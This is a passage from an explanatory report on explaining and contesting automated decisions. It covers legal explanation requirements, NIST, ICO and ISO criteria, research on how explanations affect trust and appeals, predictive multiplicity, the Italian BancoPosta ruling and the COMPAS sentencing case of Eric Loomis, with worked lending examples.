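| US: ECOA and Regulation B | Refusal of credit or a similar step, by person or machine | Specific principal reasons | Sue if the notice breaks the rules, but not demand a review |
| US: FCRA | Adverse action based on a consumer report | The credit score used and its key factors | Get the report free and dispute errors |
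| California's privacy regulations | Significant decision with little or no human judgement | How the system processed her data and how the business used the output | Opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a human |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Comment, contest it and obtain human intervention |
| Canada's federal directive | Federal decision that a system makes or supports | How and why the department decided, in more detail for high-impact systems | Use existing appeals |
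| Modernised Convention 108 (not in force at the end of 2025) | Someone applies the results of data processing to her | The reasoning behind the processing | Object, or seek a remedy under national law |
| South Korea's credit information law | Automated credit evaluation | Result, main criteria and outline of the data | Submit information, correct data and have the evaluation run again |

The Korean credit law offers the most direct route to a loan for the applicant with a stranger's late payment in her file. She would qualify once the lender removed the entry and ran its model again. An American lender would owe her an accurate reason for the first refusal, but she would probably have to apply again after correcting the entry.

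## What makes an explanation good enough, and does receiving one help?

Where laws require an explanation, it must be "meaningful", "specific" or "clear", but regulators and courts are largely left to decide what those words mean. The American standards agency NIST, Britain's data protection regulator and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published more detailed guidance. All of it describes what a good explanation does or contains, but none of it sets a threshold for when an explanation is good enough.

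An explanation could meet such a standard without helping the applicant. It helps her if it lets her understand the decision, improve her next application or get a mistake corrected. Researchers have more often measured whether people trust a decision or consider it fair, but people can come to trust a decision that is wrong.

### What the standards ask for

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) sets out NIST's position. The "explanation" principle requires only that a system supply some evidence or reason, which need not be correct, informative or intelligible. The "meaningful" principle requires that the intended reader understand the explanation. "Explanation accuracy" roughly means faithfulness to how the system produced its output. Under "knowledge limits", a system should indicate when it cannot give a reliable answer. For example,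 a program that identifies birds should report that it found no bird when given a photograph of an apple.

None of these principles requires the decision to be right. If a lender refuses someone a loan because of a stranger's late payment and tells her so, the explanation is accurate even though the decision is bad.

Researchers test whether an explanation is meaningful by asking readers to predict what the system would decide in a new case, or in the same case with one fact changed. They can test its accuracy by removing the features it lists as important and measuring how much the output changes. They also ask readers how satisfied they are, but readers can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood.

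The British guidance is ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*. The ICO is the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and the Turing Institute does research on data science and AI. The guidance has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, but in July 2026 it still listed six types of explanation. The chapter that defines them is the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*:

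- rationale: the reasons for the decision, in plain language
- responsibility: who developed and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review
- data: what information went into the decision, and from which sources
- fairness: what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably
- safety and performance: how accurate, reliable, secure and robust the system is
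- impact: how the system and its decisions may affect the person and society

Any of the six types of explanation can describe the process, to show that the organisation designed and ran its system responsibly, or the outcome in one person's case. The organisation does not have to give everyone all six.

TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability whose first edition came out in September 2025, describes methods and the aims they can serve (ISO/IEC, 2025). The March 2025 draft defined two properties that a lender could test. Behavioural accuracy is how well the decisions a reader would expect from the explanation match the system's actual decisions. Simulatability is how well people can work out the system's output in their heads.

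The draft ISO/IEC specification is looser about what counts as an explanation. An explanation can give a rationale, meaning information on which the system based its decision, or a justification, meaning information that would be sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose a gap in employment produced an applicant's rating, but the letter sent to the applicant gives a lack of management experience as the reason. The letter could count as an explanation if that lack would have been reason enough to reject the applicant. It would still fail NIST's accuracy principle, and a lender that misstated its reasons in this way would break the American rule on accurate reasons. An organisation that says it follows the specification should therefore say whether it provides rationales or justifications.

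### One letter, criterion by criterion

The invented lender's best letter so far has two sentences:

> We refuse anyone who has both a late payment and high debt. If you had only one of these, we would have approved you.

The table applies each criterion to it, using the draft definitions for ISO/IEC.

| Guidance | Criterion | Met? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | Explanation | Yes | The letter gives a reason |
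| | Meaningful | Probably | The wording is plain, but nobody has tested it on applicants |
| | Explanation accuracy | Yes | Both sentences agree with the lender's table of risks |
| | Knowledge limits | No | The letter does not mention how reliable the estimate is |
| ICO | Rationale | Mostly | It states the rule but not the evidence for it |
| | Responsibility | No | It names nobody who could review the decision |
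| | Data | Partly | It identifies two entries but not their sources |
| | Fairness | No | It does not mention how the lender treats similar people |
| | Safety and performance | No | It does not mention how often the model is wrong |
| | Impact | Partly | It shows what would have changed the result, but not what the refusal may lead to |
| ISO/IEC | Behavioural accuracy | Yes | Every decision it leads her to expect is the one the lender would make |
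| | Simulatability | Yes | She has only two facts to combine |

The letter does well on the reason for the refusal and badly on almost everything else. For an applicant with a stranger's late payment in her file, the most serious omissions are the source of the entry and the name of someone who can review it. The lender could supply both in two more sentences:

> The late payment is dated March 2025 and comes from our own records. You can have a member of staff review this decision by calling the number below.

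She would then know that the lender, not a credit bureau, made the mistake, and whom to tell. The British guidance links responsibility to challenging a decision for this reason.

The missing information about reliability could matter too. If the lender based its 40 per cent estimate on 1,000 past borrowers with all three marks, 400 of whom defaulted, a standard 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from 37 to 43 per cent. If it had only ten such borrowers, four of whom defaulted, the interval runs from about 12 to 74 per cent, which includes values well below the 20 per cent threshold, so the case for refusing her would be weak. Huang and Grote point out that a model's uncertainty about a decision can help someone argue for overturning it, even though it isn't really an explanation.

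An approval can also fall outside a model's knowledge limits. Someone who has never borrowed has no late payments and no high debt, so if she has been in her job long enough, the lender's table gives her the same 5 per cent risk as a person who has repaid loans for twenty years. A system designed to stay within its knowledge limits would send her file to an officer.

### Where the criteria conflict

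The lender could add its error rates, the results of its bias tests and the number of past borrowers behind each estimate. The letter would then meet more of the criteria, but fewer people would read to the end. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between accuracy and meaning. A detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to most readers, and a shorter, simpler one may leave out much of what the system does. They let the required level of detail vary with the audience, much as a neuroscientist explains a finding differently to a colleague and to her parents.

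Some evidence suggests that more detail can reduce understanding. In one experiment, people could predict the output of a house-price model better when the model was less transparent, perhaps because the more transparent one gave them too much information. In another, however, people without AI training understood a system's actions best when they saw two kinds of explanation together, so length alone is a poor guide to how well an explanation works. Human experts also have trouble explaining things clearly. A review of how forensic scientists present evidence to juries found most types of explanation misleading or prone to confusion.

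A lender whose model uses thirty features has to omit some from its explanation, and the guidance does not specify which. The lender could reasonably test a short letter by asking readers the questions applicants will use it to answer, such as what would happen if they paid off their debt or if a late payment turned out to be someone else's, and comparing their answers with the model's decisions. Details that don't change readers' answers can go into a longer document for those who want it.

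A conversation could also help. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could explain itself in a two-way exchange, asking questions as well as answering them. Language models can now hold such a conversation, so an applicant could start with the short letter and ask for more. The lender would still need to check the answers against the model's calculations.

The purposes of an explanation can also conflict. The ICO lists challenging a decision as a purpose of all six of its types of explanation except impact. It lists trust or reassurance as a purpose of four types, three of which (data, fairness, and safety and performance) have both purposes. A lender that mainly wants to reassure people will select different facts from one that wants them to find its mistakes, though the same facts can sometimes serve both purposes, because an applicant who finds no fault in them has good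 reason to be reassured.

Fairness is a good example. The ICO suggests using counterfactual scenarios to show whether someone similar, but of a different ethnicity or gender, would have received the same decision. The invented lender doesn't record ethnicity, so it could truthfully write to everyone it refuses:

> We would have made the same decision if you had belonged to a different ethnic group.

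That would still be true if short employment were much more common in one group because employers there discriminate, and if the lender's estimates were too high for that group. The sentence shows only that ethnicity isn't one of the three features. Comparing error rates between groups would be more informative, though less reassuring if the rates differed.

### What do people value in an explanation?

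Much of the research on recipients measures perceived fairness, including two examples cited in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026). Binns and colleagues (2018), among others, found that affected people judge algorithmic decisions by criteria such as dignity, whether they can contest the decision and whether they are reduced to a data point. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) found that people in a loan scenario value both explanations and the ability to contest a decision. The loan study kept the system's performance constant, so it could not show whether people care more about explanations when a lender makes more mistakes.

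Wang and colleagues tested this question directly. They recruited 1,919 people in the United States who were looking for work and showed each of them eight pairs of hiring systems. In each pair, participants chose the system they would rather have evaluate them. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and which safeguards it offered. The table gives the average effect of each change on the chance that people chose a system:

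| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 percentage points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
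| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

An explanation therefore mattered to people, though less than half as much as the reduction in errors. People valued the safeguards about as much in systems that made few mistakes as in systems that made many, which suggests that getting mistakes corrected was not their main reason for wanting them. As wrongful rejections rose from 10 to 30 per cent, the effects of the human review, the human option and the audit changed by less than five percentage points, which the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for a negligible change. The effect of an explanation followed the same pattern.

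These results fit the idea that people value procedures partly as a sign of respect. Wang and colleagues also cite older research in which people judged a decision fairer if they had been able to give their views, even when it was too late to change the outcome. Another study they cite fits this idea less well. People wanted interpretable systems at every level of accuracy but rated interpretability as less important when accuracy was higher, which suggests that they wanted it partly because they feared errors.

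Participants in Wang and colleagues' study saw only the words "Meaningful explanation" or "No explanation given" in a list of features and never read an explanation itself. The 12.8 points therefore measure how much the promise of an explanation appealed to them. An employer that made this promise could attract applicants about as well whether the explanation it later sent was useful or worthless.

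### Do explanations make people less likely to appeal?

*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 adults in Britain to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants received an explanation of how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation.

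On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. The press release omits standard deviations, so readers cannot tell how large these differences are compared with the normal variation between people.

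The most worrying result is that the two explanations differed so little in their effect. An account of how an AI works does little to help a litigant judge whether the ruling against her was right. Yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, compared with 0.93 for the explanation of the AI's recommendation. Most of the effect therefore did not require any information about why the AI had recommended ruling against her.

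The researchers report that participants' sense of respect was the strongest link between explanations and trust, accounting for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship. Kolářová and Schmude offer a plausible reason. People tend to see decision systems as expressing the intentions and values of the institutions that use them. If so, a litigant may take an explanation as a sign of how the court regards her, as well as information about the system.

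Participants only imagined losing a case, and they might not do what they said they would if money or custody were at stake. The press release also mentions no comparison between correct and incorrect rulings. Research on real cases could fill these gaps, but *AI and justice* (2026), the Nuffield Foundation's review of AI in the British justice system, found no study of how an AI-assisted process there had affected the people whose cases it handled. The evaluations it found examined the operators' experience instead.

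### When fewer complaints mean more mistakes

A lower intention to appeal can be a good result. Someone who has rightly lost her case may save money and months of worry by accepting the ruling, and an explanation that shows her why she lost has served its purpose. But explanations may also discourage people with a good case from appealing.

Suppose the invented lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them because of false entries in their files. The numbers below are also invented, and they assume that every wrongly refused applicant who complains gets the decision reversed:

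| Letter | Complaints from the 100 wrongly refused | Complaints from the other 900 | Total | Mistakes left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 450 | 500 | 50 |
| Soothing | 40 | 360 | 400 | 60 |
| Informative | 80 | 360 | 440 | 20 |

A lender that wanted as few complaints as possible would send the soothing letter, although it leaves more mistakes uncorrected than sending no explanation at all. Neither the total number of complaints nor the applicants' average trust would reveal this. A better measure of an explanation is

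P(complains | the refusal was wrong) − P(complains | the refusal was right)

The difference between the two groups' complaint rates is zero for the soothing letter, since 40 per cent of each group complain. It is 0.4 for the informative letter, since 80 per cent of the wrongly refused complain and 40 per cent of the others do.

To raise this difference, a letter has to contain something that an applicant can compare with her own knowledge. The lender's two-sentence letter does, because it implies that she has a late payment, and she may know that she has never missed one. Compare it with this:

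> Our system compares your details with those of thousands of past borrowers. Our staff test it every year for accuracy and fairness.

All of that could be true, and it sounds considerate, but nothing in it could turn out to be false in her own case. An explanation of this kind is therefore no use for finding mistakes, and neither is the sentence about belonging to a different ethnic group. Both would still fit within a fairness or safety explanation under the British guidance, and both would count as explanations under NIST's weakest principle.

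Respect may be worth having even if it changes no outcomes. Some philosophers hold that institutions owe reasons to the people they judge, and Wang and colleagues' participants apparently wanted more than the correction of errors. But a lender that chooses an empty letter because it discourages complaints gives only the appearance of respect. The ISO/IEC drafters seem to have been aware of a similar problem, since they listed "excessive persuasion" among their concerns.

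Institutions also differ in how much they lose from undetected mistakes. A lender has some reason to want an informative letter, since false entries in an applicant's record lead it to reject good customers. An employer with fifty good applicants for one job loses little by wrongly rejecting one of them, and may prefer the letter that gets the fewest replies.

Researchers could test for this problem by giving participants a file of facts to learn as their own, planting a false entry in half of the lender's copies, and recording who disputes the refusal after each kind of letter. A regulator could run a similar test on real decisions by checking a random sample of refusals for errors, whether or not anyone had complained, and then comparing how often the rightly and wrongly refused applicants had complained.

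## What does a person need in order to overturn a decision?

An applicant who contests a refusal has to persuade the lender to reverse it. She argues that the lender should have approved her as she was, so she needs evidence about the decision it made. A letter written for recourse gives her little to argue with, because it covers only what to change about herself.

This table compares the lender's actual decision with the two kinds of correct decision that Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish:

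| Decision | The lender refuses her if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | She would default | y = 1 |
| Epistemically correct | More than 20% of people with her true features would default | p(x) > τ |
| Actual | The model's estimate from her recorded features is above 20% | p̂(x̃) > τ |

Nobody can observe whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. Most disputes therefore have to be about the true risk for people like her, or about new facts that set her apart from them.

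These definitions hold the lender to its own standards, which helps in practice because most disputes never reach a court, and in a negotiation the lender can hardly reject a principle it has adopted. But the applicant cannot use this approach to attack the principle itself. If she thinks a 20 per cent threshold is too strict, or that the past loans reflect discrimination, she needs an ethical or legal argument, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave those aside.

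### Why an explanation rarely proves a mistake

Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find grounds to challenge a decision by comparing its explanation with their own sense of what is reasonable. In one test on the German Credit data, a decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, which implies that asking for more money made someone a better risk.

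That looks absurd, and the tree probably made a mistake, but the mistake may have been the approval at 1,382. If most people with this record default, the refusal was right, and a lender that noticed the problem should refuse both requests. The counterfactual shows that two very similar people get different decisions, but not which decision is wrong.

A flaw that LIME reveals in a model may not make the decision wrong. Suppose the true risk is 30 per cent for a small loan and 32 per cent for a larger one, but the model estimates 35 and 33. It wrongly rates the larger loan as less risky, but refusing both is still correct if the threshold is 20 per cent.

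The argument is less convincing for Anchors. An applicant might believe that anyone with substantial savings should get a loan, while the anchor shows that the model refuses everyone with a certain account status and a long repayment period. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that the model is wrong about someone to whom both rules apply, though perhaps not about the applicant herself. But their counterexample uses a person whom the savings rule does not cover. If the rule is correct and she has the savings, her refusal is wrong, and she doesn't need the anchor to show it. Her difficulty is proving the rule, since many such rules have exceptions. For instance, a high salary may not make up for heavy debts.

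Freiesleben and colleagues therefore look beyond explanations to three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. The applicant could show that the late payment in her file is an error, present evidence of her ability to repay that was not among the model's inputs, or show that an equally accurate model puts her risk at 18 per cent.

### Correcting a false record

Without the late payment, the lender's model estimates her risk at 14 per cent. If the model is right about people with high debt and short employment, the refusal was epistemically incorrect. To deny this, the lender would have to doubt a model it relies on for everyone else.

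To make this argument, she needs a copy of her data and what Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access, the ability to run the model on a limited number of altered records. She should be able to change several entries at once, because if two false entries are each enough for a refusal, as in the public-housing case, correcting only one won't change the decision.

What-if access also helps when a figure is uncertain rather than false. A self-employed person whose income varies a lot from month to month could check whether the refusal depends on which month the lender used.

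If a lender refused an applicant a loan because of an error in her record, it should rerun the same model on the corrected record, even if it has since replaced that model, because she would already have the loan if the record had been correct.

The proof assumes that she can show her true features, which may be difficult. An entry in her record can belong to someone else with the same name, and she can't easily prove that she never missed a payment to a company she has never dealt with. The lender can more easily find out where the entry came from, so it seems fairer to make the lender produce the source than to make her disprove the entry.

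### Adding evidence the model never saw

The applicant might accept every entry in her file but send the lender a statement showing savings several times the size of the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The justification is an old principle in the theory of knowledge that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

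The lender has no estimate for people with her three marks and large savings, so it has to judge how much the savings matter. A 40 per cent risk of default means odds of 2 to 3, and a 20 per cent risk means odds of 1 to 4. To lower her risk from 40 to 20 per cent, evidence has to be at least roughly 2.7 times as common among borrowers with the same marks who repaid as among those who defaulted. Large savings might well meet that standard, but a kind letter from a friend probably wouldn't.

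Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a proof that taking more features into account never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. This holds for a threshold of 50 per cent, but it can fail for the invented lender. If 100 applicants each have a 15 per cent risk, the lender approves them all and makes 15 incorrect decisions on average. Suppose a new feature divides them into 50 people with a 5 per cent risk and 50 with a 25 per cent risk. The lender now makes 40 incorrect decisions on average, because it refuses the riskier half, of whom 37.5 would have repaid, and approves 2.5 people who will default.

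The lender is still better off by its own measure, because with a 20 per cent threshold one default counts as much as four wrongful refusals, but applicants are worse off because the lender refuses more of those who would have repaid. Accepting extra evidence only on appeal avoids this problem for people already refused, because the evidence can only help them. However, they will send only favourable evidence, and those with an accountant or a lawyer will find more of it, so the lender has to allow for what it isn't shown.

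### When an equally accurate model disagrees

A developer who trains a model makes many choices that the data do not determine, and some are arbitrary, such as the number that starts the program's random draws. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which is called predictive multiplicity. If the lender's model scores the applicant at 40 per cent and a second model from the same process gives 18, the lender has no more reason to believe the first figure than the second.

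That doesn't make 18 per cent the right figure. What follows from the disagreement is a limit on how reliable the process can be in her case. Imagine that the lender trains 100 such models, of which 70 refuse her and 30 approve her. If she should be refused, 30 models are wrong about her, and if she should be approved, 70 are. In general,

P(a model drawn from this process is wrong about her) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

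so here the chance is at least 30 per cent, whatever her true risk. The result assumes that the facts in her file are correct.

One objection is that anyone who tries enough models will find one that disagrees with the lender. If only 2 per cent of the equally accurate models would approve the applicant, someone who tries 100 of them has an 87 per cent chance of finding one that does. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose that the lender draw models at random, without regard to the applicant's record, and report the share that disagree. The result would support her case strongly if 45 of 100 models disagreed, but hardly at all if only two did.

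This answers the objection but leaves the lender some control over the result. A small sample tends to understate disagreement. If the models as a whole are evenly split, the smaller share in a sample of ten will average about 38 per cent instead of 50. The lender also decides what counts as the same process. If the lender fixed nearly every setting in advance, its models would agree more often without being any more accurate, so a regulator might need to specify which settings have to vary.

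Figures that Freiesleben and colleagues report for another purpose give some idea of how much models can disagree. They trained two decision trees on German Credit and tested them on 200 people, 140 of whom had good credit. One tree classified 73 per cent of the people correctly and refused 10 of the good borrowers. The other classified 68 per cent correctly and refused 37. The two must therefore have disagreed about at least 44 people, or 22 per cent. This is not strictly predictive multiplicity, because a lender would have a reason to prefer the more accurate tree. But even two models that each classify 73 per cent of people correctly could agree about everyone or disagree about as many as 54 per cent, so a lender has to measure the rate for its own models.

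Models also disagree for different reasons. If every model estimates the applicant's risk of default at between 19 and 21 per cent, she is close to the threshold, and any threshold will separate people who are nearly alike. If the estimates run from 8 to 60 per cent, the past loans provide little information about people like her, and the lender should look for more. A lender that reversed every refusal with 30 per cent disagreement among the models would in effect raise its threshold for some applicants and have to accept more defaults. Predictive multiplicity is therefore a better reason to review a refusal than to reverse it automatically.

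Training extra models and answering what-if queries costs money, and the queries may reveal trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an institution can't support challenges, perhaps it should not automate the decision. They argue that European data protection law may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence, because it lets them give their point of view and learn about the logic of a decision. In CK's case, the Court of Justice did not hold that people are entitled to all three.

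### A legal justification instead of a technical explanation

None of this helps an applicant whose record is accurate and whose risk is 40 per cent under every model, but who objects to the lender considering what time of night she applied. She needs to know why the lender thinks it is allowed to consider that. Górski argues that a refused borrower should get a legal justification, consisting of the facts of her case, the laws and contract terms that apply, and an argument connecting them.

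The argument relies on a distinction between how someone reaches a decision and how they defend it. Nobody expects a judge to describe what happened in her brain. But a judge who relies on an expert witness has to do more than report that the expert has decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank relying on a credit score should meet the same standard. Technical explanations are mainly useful to developers. When Górski and a colleague showed lawyers texts in which a program had marked the passages that most influenced its classification, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret them.

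A justification would give the midnight applicant something to dispute. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. She could argue that the time of her application is not a financial or economic circumstance. She would not learn about this rule from a SHAP value for the application time, even an accurate one.

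A justification may conceal how the lender actually reached its decision. Górski acknowledges that a judge's published reasons may leave out the biases and intuitions that influenced her, and the same can happen when a decision uses a score. In the *Loomis* case, the court accepted the secret risk score where the judge had separate reasons for the sentence. Those reasons are a fair account of the sentence if the judge would have passed it without the score, but otherwise they leave out the part that the defendant most needed to challenge.

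Górski suggests that language models could write justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them in line with expert knowledge, but warns that the results may only seem convincing. The lender could check a draft by removing the facts it mentions one at a time and running the model again. The invented applicant's late payment and debt would pass this test, but her short employment would fail. If several facts are each enough for a refusal, the lender would have to remove them together.

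With that check, a justification adds to a technical explanation rather than replacing it. The calculation shows which facts led to the refusal, and the justification gives reasons for using them. Górski partly accepts this, since the proposal lets staff use technical methods to find out what a system did before they explain it to the customer.

### What can a human reviewer put right?

Someone at the lender has to consider the applicant's evidence, and the reviewer needs different information and powers depending on what she is arguing:

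| The applicant's argument | What the reviewer has to see | What the reviewer has to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| An entry is false | The entry, its source and her evidence | Correct it and rerun the model |
| The model missed something | Her evidence and the list of features | Approve her despite the score |
| Other models disagree | The range of their estimates | Ask for more information and decide on the whole file |
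| The lender should not use this fact | The justification and the relevant law | Disregard the fact and have the rule changed |

The list of features the model uses matters because evidence may duplicate something the model has already counted. If a person sends proof of a long career, a reviewer who doesn't know whether the model already includes career length might credit them for it twice.

A reviewer who can only confirm that the computer produced the score cannot correct anything. Górski cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which opaque risk assessments contributed to discrimination against families. Officials were involved, but they relied on the results because the "computer said so".

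Asking reviewers to ignore the score may not improve their decisions. In the hotel-review experiment, people mostly kept their own answer when a much more accurate system disagreed with them. A loan officer who makes her own guess about the applicant's risk may likewise do worse than the model. She is more likely to improve the decision when she has information the model lacked, such as whose late payment it was. The lender should therefore direct reviewers to any new information in the complaint.

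The rate at which reviews reverse decisions is hard to interpret. In the earlier example of the lender's letters, 80 of the 440 complaints after the informative letter were justified. A perfect reviewer would reverse 18 per cent of the decisions complained about, and a careless one who missed half of the mistakes would reverse 9 per cent. After the soothing letter, 40 of the 400 complaints were justified, so a perfect reviewer would reverse 10 per cent. A reversal rate of about 10 per cent could therefore mean that the reviewers are careless or that the letters discouraged the people with the best cases.

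Checking a random sample of refusals would show which is true, provided the sample included refusals that reviewers had upheld. The Nuffield Foundation's review found no studies of the people affected by AI-assisted justice in Britain, and therefore none on how often their results change when a decision is reconsidered.

### Who refused the loan?

Before asking for a review, a person has to know which institution made the decision. In October 2026 Italy's data protection authority ruled on a complaint from an employee of Poste Italiane, the postal company. She had applied through a staff portal for a loan sold under Poste's BancoPosta brand, but the lender was Deutsche Bank, which refused her.

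In Contestability's research note *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds*, Kerry Thornhill reports that the bank told the authority that applicants learn only the final outcome, from Poste, and see none of the credit analysis. The bank could send Poste a note about its reasons so that Poste could explain the refusal. According to the complaint, the note about this applicant contained her existing financial commitments and net income, and Poste staff who handled loans could read it.

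According to the complaint described in *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice* (Rijo, 2026), the application form had no space for her salary because Poste supplied the figure to the bank. The information about her commitments came from a credit information system. An applicant in her position who suspected a mistake might therefore have to deal with an employer, a credit database and a bank, although only the bank made the decision.

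The two companies' contracts described each as processing data on the other's behalf. The authority found that both used the data for their own purposes, so each company's privacy notice should have named the other as a recipient. Poste said it kept its notice short because of "privacy fatigue", but the authority rejected that defence. It fined Poste €48,000 and Deutsche Bank €33,000, amounts also reported in imgpress' *Prestiti BancoPosta sanzione di 48mila euro a Poste Italiane* (2026). The bank has six months to revise its notice.

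The rulings concern privacy notices. The authority did not find that the refusal was automated or assess whether the bank had explained it adequately. The complainant knew about Deutsche Bank, since she first complained about the bank alone and the authority later asked whether she wanted to include Poste. But another applicant who had only Poste's notice could easily have asked for reasons from a company that had not made the decision.

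Both companies deleted her data during the investigation, as she had asked. That may have been what she wanted from a privacy complaint, but an applicant who wants a refusal reversed should get a copy of the file before asking for its deletion, because deleting it may destroy the evidence of the mistake.

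## What changes when people are judged by predicted risk?

An applicant with a copy of her file may be able to prove that an entry is false, but nothing in it can prove that she would have repaid the loan. A bank statement could settle whether "You paid late in March 2025" is true. But "Your risk of default is 40 per cent" is a prediction, which the invented lender bases on other borrowers with the same three marks, so she has no single fact to dispute.

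She could not prove the score wrong by repaying, either. Suppose another lender gives her the same loan and she pays every instalment on time. The 40 per cent estimate may still have been right, because it implied that 60 of every 100 such borrowers would repay, and she may be one of the 60. Only the results of many similar loans could show that the estimate was wrong, and she has no access to those.

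### Which group is she in?

The applicant's predicted risk also depends on which borrowers count as similar to her. If the lender's eight possible records are equally common, the average risk is 18 per cent among all applicants, just under 20 per cent among those with short employment and 27 per cent among those with a late payment. She belongs to all three groups, and all three averages can be correct. With a threshold of 20 per cent, the lender would approve her if it knew only about her employment and refuse her if it knew only about the late payment.

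The lender uses the narrowest group that its records can define, which makes sense because using a broader average would mean ignoring something it knows. But the lender chose what to record. If it started recording savings, it would divide the applicant's group again, and her score could change even though nothing about her had changed.

Defendants in American courts have the same difficulty with COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. Its developer's guide, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin quoted in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), describes risk assessment as "about predicting group behavior". The state's corrections department gives the example of a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision, who will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. He gains little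 by proving that he has never hurt anyone, because the score isn't based on a claim that he has.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

Even if a predicted 40 per cent risk of default is accurate, a lender that refuses such applicants never finds out which 60 of every 100 would have repaid. It sees defaults only among the people it approved, because refused applicants have no loan to repay.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes companies with this gap in their data. Upstart, an online lender, knows about defaults only among people who got loans, and HireVue, which sells hiring software, trains its models on people employers have already hired.

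The gap makes some errors last longer than others. If the lender underestimates a group's risk, it will approve them, lose money and notice. If it overestimates the risk, it will keep refusing them and never see the repayments that would correct its estimate. The lender could check by approving 50 randomly chosen applicants with all three marks. About 20 would default if the 40 per cent estimate were right, but only seven or eight if the true figure were 15 per cent. The experiment would cost money, so a lender satisfied with its profits has little reason to try it.

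A judge who detains someone before trial also can't learn whether he would have come to court. If she releases him and he commits a crime, everyone can see it. That probably pushes judges, and whoever sets the thresholds for them, towards detention.

### Data, prediction and policy

The refused applicant might dispute the data (whether the late payment is hers), the prediction (whether 40 of every 100 people with her record default) or the policy. The lender's policy is to refuse everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20 per cent, but it could instead lend them less or ask for a guarantor.

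Most explanations cover only the data and the prediction. Feature attributions and counterfactuals both take the threshold as given. If the applicant's file is correct and the estimate is accurate, she can challenge only the lender's policy, but even the two-sentence letter states that policy without giving reasons she could dispute.

Choosing what the model predicts is also a policy decision. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data are records of arrests. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues warn that arrests differ systematically from crimes, because the police arrest more people in the places and groups they watch most closely. A defendant could therefore have good reason to object even if their file is correct and the model accurately estimates their risk of arrest.

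### What could Eric Loomis challenge?

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores for three kinds of risk, each on a scale from one to ten, and all three were high. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

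Loomis could check much of the data. The COMPAS report listed 21 questions about his record and their answers, such as 12 previous arrests, and he could have pointed out any mistakes.

He could do far less to challenge the prediction. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated its weights as a trade secret. His expert witness testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the state's highest court had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had nevertheless denied Northpointe's request to file a brief about it.

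The court decided that Loomis had enough information to challenge his scores, because he could verify the answers and argue that other facts made the scores inaccurate. This is reasonable as a way to check the data, but it is unconvincing as a way to challenge the prediction, because he could not tell which facts had raised his scores most. If it was the 12 arrests, he could have argued that some of them were for minor matters. That argument would have been irrelevant if his age at first arrest had mattered more.

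His appeal did lead the court to limit how judges use COMPAS scores. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence, and any report containing the scores must include a warning that, among other things, COMPAS identifies high-risk groups and not "a particular high-risk individual".

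But Loomis's sentence stood. The sentencing judge had said afterwards that it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. A defendant who claims that a judge relied on an improper factor has to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, which is very hard when the main evidence is the judge's own account. The experiment with the swapped photographs showed that people can sincerely give reasons that did not determine their choices.

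### Accurate scores and unequal errors

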